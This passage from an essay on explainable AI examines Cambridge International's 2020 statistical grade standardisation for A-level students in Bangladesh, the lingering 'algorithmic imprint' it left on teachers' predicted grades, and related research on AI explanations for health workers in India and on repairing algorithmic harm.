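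Better tools may remove some of these limits, and auditors who can read a model's internals may protect people who will never read them. But the facts that Nadia and the firewall analysts lacked were not in the model. A perfect translation of the lending software's workings would show a limit of three loans, and only someone who knew the new rules would recognise it as a mistake. The analysts could not have learned from any readout of the firewall system whether their employer would stand by them if they followed its advice and it was wrong.

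## The 2020 A-level grades in Bangladesh

Unlike the firewall analysts, who could leave their tool unused, students in Bangladesh who were preparing for British A-level exams in June 2020 could not opt out when the exam boards replaced the exams with a calculation. They were affected people rather than end users, because they never used the system that graded them. Ehsan studied the case with Riedl and two researchers from Data & Society, Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf.

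A-levels are the exams that British students take at the end of school, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. Students sit them in more than 160 countries, many of them former British colonies. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) report in *The Algorithmic Imprint* that registration in Bangladesh cost about $574 per subject, and that some families save for years or borrow to pay for the exams and the coaching. The grades also matter for university admission within Bangladesh. At Dhaka University, earlier results make up 80 of the 200 points for admission, according to *Cambridge's mockery with students' future*, an angry article in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard.

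Starting in July 2021, Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them in Dhaka. They interviewed 44 of the 47 twice. Many were afraid of retribution, so the researchers worked through local contacts and spent months winning their trust. People recruited this way can tell researchers what happened and how it felt, but not how common their reactions were.

### How the boards calculated the grades

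Two British boards, Cambridge International and Pearson Edexcel, offer the exams in Bangladesh. Ehsan and colleagues mainly describe Cambridge's timetable. Around 20 March 2020, Cambridge cancelled its exams in the UK because of the pandemic, and three days later it cancelled them everywhere else. Schools then had until 16 June to submit a predicted grade for every student in every subject and a ranking of the students with no ties.

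Cambridge called the last step "statistical standardisation". *Explaining our statistical standardisation process in more detail* (Cambridge International, 2020) describes a formula that estimated what share of a school's students should reach each grade in each subject. The formula combined the worldwide results for 2019 with the school's results from the previous three years, giving more weight to large and recent groups. The fewer past results a school had, the more the worldwide results counted, and a school new to the subject got the worldwide distribution.

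If a school had 20 physics students and the formula calculated that 19% of them would earn the top grade, A*, that came to 3.8 students. Cambridge rounded such numbers towards the teachers' prediction, so a school that had predicted six A*s got four, and a school that had predicted two got three. The A*s went to the highest-ranked students, so if the teachers had predicted six, the fifth and sixth students lost theirs, however good their work was.

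On 11 August Cambridge International (2020) issued more than 950,000 grades worldwide. Just over half matched the predictions, and most of the others were lower. Students protested in several countries, and those in Bangladesh risked arrest. On 17 August Cambridge International announced that nobody would receive less than the predicted grade and that students could keep any higher grade the formula had given them. This rule guaranteed that all 33 students in the study would end up with the same grades as before or better ones, so that outcome is not evidence that the final grades were right.

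### Why the method fitted Bangladesh badly

The procedure assumed that students' earlier work shows how they would have done in the exam. Teachers and students told Ehsan and colleagues that students in Bangladesh do their serious studying in the last 30 to 60 days before the exams, because only the exams count. Few of their schools had kept careful records of classwork, since nobody had needed them before. Many schools improvised, and some set online mock exams made up of past papers from the last five to ten years. For a student with five subjects, this meant 25 to 50 years' worth of papers. Many students used the official answer keys, and one called this "the fair thing to do" in the circumstances.

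Teachers in Bangladesh also mark mock exams strictly to make students work harder, and many expected the algorithm to correct for this. Ehsan and colleagues call this assumption unfounded, but it was partly right. According to Cambridge's explanation, a school whose predictions were low compared with its past results would receive higher grades. But the formula had no information about how teachers marked, so if a strict school had an unusually strong year, its predictions could match its past results and its students would get no correction.

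The boards had reason to adjust the grades, because teachers' predictions were higher than the results of the previous three years. Even after the adjustment, Cambridge's A-level results were better than in 2019. Without adjustment, students with generous teachers gain an advantage over students with strict ones. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper named after a slogan of the British protesters, Stinson (2022) argues that it is reasonable to correct for the usual gap between a school's own grades and its exam results, as long as its staff and marking habits stay much the same. That correction could have suited Bangladesh's strict mock exams if the schools had kept the necessary records.

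Stinson objects to tying each student's grade so closely to the school's history. Under England's model, a school that had never had an A* could not get one. Cambridge's formula was slightly less strict because it included worldwide results. Even at such a school, the predicted number of A* grades would be a small fraction rather than zero, and rounding towards the prediction would turn that fraction into one A*. A second brilliant student in the same year would still not have got an A*.

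Cambridge defended the adjustment as fair because the model "was run in the same way for all candidates in all countries", as quoted in the British Council's *What method has Cambridge used to award grades to students*. Ehsan and colleagues propose a different standard, situated fairness, which judges a system from the accounts of the people who live with it. They base it on the work of Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar who argued that everyone observes a technology from a particular position. The participants' accounts revealed a problem that the uniform rule had hidden. Schools that kept classwork records could routinely supply them when asked, while schools without them had to make something up.

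Such accounts can reveal a bad assumption, but they can't establish what grade anyone deserved. A student whose generous teacher predicted an A may find the final result fair, while another with a strict teacher may not. Deciding between them requires a standard that applies to both, which Cambridge was trying to provide.

### What remained after the withdrawal

Ehsan's main claim is that withdrawing the algorithm didn't undo its effects. An invented example shows how this could happen. Salma and Imran are equally good at chemistry, and their teacher wants to give both an A. The ranking allows no ties, so the teacher puts Salma first and, to justify the order, lowers Imran's predicted grade to a B. The formula leaves both grades as they are. When Cambridge drops the formula, Imran is entitled to his predicted grade, which is still a B. He has lost an A because of a ranking made only for the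 formula.

Ehsan and colleagues call such an effect, which remains after an algorithm is withdrawn, an algorithmic imprint. One teacher told them that "the ghost of the algorithm is still there". Every teacher they asked said they would have graded differently without the ranking.

But Cambridge required schools to rank students *within* each grade, so Imran's teacher could have given both students an A and ranked Imran one place lower. His rank would then have stopped mattering on 17 August. The ranking affected final grades only where it had changed a teacher's prediction. Ehsan and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or whether teachers separated equal students by lowering one grade or raising the other. They could have asked the teachers to grade the same students again without a ranking and compared the results.

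They also count the predicted grades as part of the imprint, which seems too broad because, with the exams cancelled, the boards would probably have needed teachers' grades even without an algorithm. They overlook a more direct imprint. Some students kept a grade that the formula had raised above their teacher's prediction, so Cambridge never withdrew the algorithm's result for them.

Other effects were emotional. Most participants still felt wronged after their grades had improved. In Georgia Tech's *The Algorithm and the Damage Done*, Ehsan recalls asking himself, "Why are people still angry even if their results aren't bad?" He found part of the answer in his interviews. In the second round, the researchers introduced the idea of the imprint and asked participants to reflect on their experience with it in mind. One student replied that "something always felt off" and that the metaphor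 helped to connect the dots. People who have just heard an explanation for a vague feeling may well adopt it, so the second interviews are weak evidence that the algorithm's imprint caused the anger. The lost exams and a week of panic could also have caused it.

### Who decided and who took the blame

Ehsan aims to ensure that people who "aren't at the table do not end up on the menu", according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Ehsan and colleagues attribute the grading algorithm to Ofqual, England's exam regulator. But in April 2020 Cambridge International told schools that it had developed the process itself, in discussion with other exam boards, governments and universities, and that Ofqual had developed a similar one for England. Pearson announced an approach similar to Ofqual's for its international exams in *Understanding how grades will be awarded* (2020). Cambridge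 thanked schools for their feedback, but everyone the researchers asked in Bangladesh said the boards had not sought their views on how to assess students.

Teachers took the blame because students couldn't reach anyone in the UK. On results day, one teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours and felt like a villain for the first time in more than twenty years of teaching. The boards hadn't paid teachers for the extra work, and some suspected that they had been made to rank students partly so that teachers would share the blame if something went wrong. After the reversal, many students apologised. The teacher with the missed calls was touched by the flowers but still angry at the boards for using teachers "as human shields".

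Participants often described this as colonialism. One student spoke of paying "my colonizer in the UK" for a certificate to prove that a Bangladeshi was "no dumber than a local UK kid". The student said their family might have chosen a Bangladeshi qualification if universities abroad had accepted it as readily. Such families couldn't easily go elsewhere when the British boards changed the rules. For three days in March, Cambridge had cancelled exams only in the UK, which another student took as proof that it cared only about the safety of British students. Ehsan extends the comparison to the algorithm's after-effects, telling Georgia Tech that "just because colonizers leave, does not mean colonialism has left".

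Students in England faced a similar algorithm and were also furious, so the colonial past doesn't explain why the boards adjusted the grades. It better explains how much influence each group of students had. The Business Standard's *Cambridge International to re-grade A-Level results soon* (2020) credited the reversal to protests by students, guardians and schools. Cambridge announced the change on the day England abandoned its own adjustment, and explained that its students had to compete on equal terms with students who held similar qualifications. Both the protests and the English decision may have mattered. If England had kept its adjustment, though, the Bangladeshi students would have had to persuade a foreign exam board over which they had little power.

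### What an earlier explanation could have changed

Cambridge International explained the adjustment late. On 17 June, the day after the deadline for grades, it promised to give schools more details the following week. According to Ehsan and colleagues, the first details came around 31 July. Cambridge published the full formula only on 11 August, the day it released the results.

If Cambridge had published it in April, Imran's teacher might have realised that the ranking didn't require a lower grade. Teachers who relied on the algorithm to correct their strict marking could have predicted the grades they really expected. Cambridge had little reason to fear that schools would exploit the information, because inflated predictions affected only the rounding and could gain a school at most one extra student at or above each grade.

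However, students and teachers could have done nothing about the main problems, because they couldn't change their school's past results or recover records that had never existed. In June, Cambridge International told schools not to send information about unusual year groups, because it couldn't use this in the calculation. In a letter of 5 August, it advised students who were unhappy with their grades to talk to their school, and mentioned further study or a later exam as options. Schools could request checks after the results, but the letter offered students no way to challenge the formula themselves.

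Most people could follow Cambridge International's *Explaining our statistical standardisation process* (2020), which leaves out the formula and uses simple pictures to show how 3.8 expected A*s become four. A student who understood it would have known why a grade had fallen, but the grade would have stayed the same.

Protest did more than explanation to change the grades, and the protesters barely needed the formula. Only two of the 47 participants recognised it in the interviews. The interviews are a poor test of understanding because they began almost a year after the results, and Ehsan and colleagues didn't test whether any explanation would have helped. But students could see that their grades were lower than they had expected, and many objected at once. They could do this because the boards had applied one method to everybody on the same day. A rejected loan applicant has no such group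 to protest with, so may need an explanation more.

### Explanations for people elsewhere in the Global South

Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, showed AI explanations to 35 community health workers in rural India. Such workers are usually women with a high-school education and a few weeks of medical training. Each worker photographed a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow, and an app appeared to diagnose jaundice. The app was a mock-up that gave prepared answers and explained them with simplified LIME and SHAP charts.

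The workers thought the charts described the symptoms of jaundice, but the charts showed which features had influenced the app. The colours also confused them because they already associated those colours with other things. They took the diagnosis as certain and sometimes doubted their own expertise because of it. Yet they strongly wanted explanations in a real app, partly because they expected to learn from them and to gain their patients' trust. This is worrying because a worker who misreads a chart and shows it to a parent could make both of them more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

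*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of how chatbots could help train such workers, cites these misreadings as a reason for designers to protect the workers' own judgement. Okolo (2023), in *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, shares Ehsan's complaint that explanations mostly serve technical people, and adds that they take little account of cultural differences. For example, most interfaces are still designed for a single user, even in places where several people share one phone. Okolo also favours participatory design and advises researchers to consider solutions without AI. One of the Bangladeshi students similarly asked why the boards had added an algorithm to the grading if they could manage without one.

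Better charts would not have helped the A-level students, who had no decision to make with them. Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI*, a position paper for Ehsan's workshop. They write that India's institutions for holding AI systems to account are weak or missing, and conclude that researchers should develop explanations that rural people can understand and use themselves. But people can do less with an explanation when those institutions are weaker.

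### Repair after the harm

Ehsan and colleagues mostly recommend prevention. They want designers to consider in advance what an algorithm will demand of people and what it will leave behind, and regulators to include this in their assessments. In *After Harm*, Wong and Rieder (2025) use the Bangladeshi case to argue that prevention does little for people already harmed. Following the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, they call for moral repair, in which those responsible not only withdraw the system, reverse its decisions and pay compensation, but also admit the wrong, apologise and give assurances that it won't happen again. Ehsan also suggested reparations in his interview with Georgia Tech, but the article doesn't specify who should pay or how much.

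The boards did little to repair the damage. In its notice of 17 August, Cambridge thanked schools for their patience but did not apologise. The students, who had far less to apologise for, did more when they brought flowers to their teachers.

Wong and Rieder recognise that it can be hard to find a culprit when many people and systems have contributed to a harm. They propose that the community should then take on the repair. This may comfort the victims, but it could let the organisation responsible avoid its share. In this case the culprit was easy to find, because Cambridge had designed the process, chosen the formula and issued the grades.

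Apologies are also easy to make. Wong and Rieder argue for them on philosophical grounds but give no evidence that they help the victims of algorithms, and an apology alone would have left Imran with his B. The boards could have paid the teachers for their work and let them submit new grades without a ranking. University deadlines would have made that difficult in August, but the boards could have asked teachers to list the grades they had changed because of the ranking, and corrected those later.
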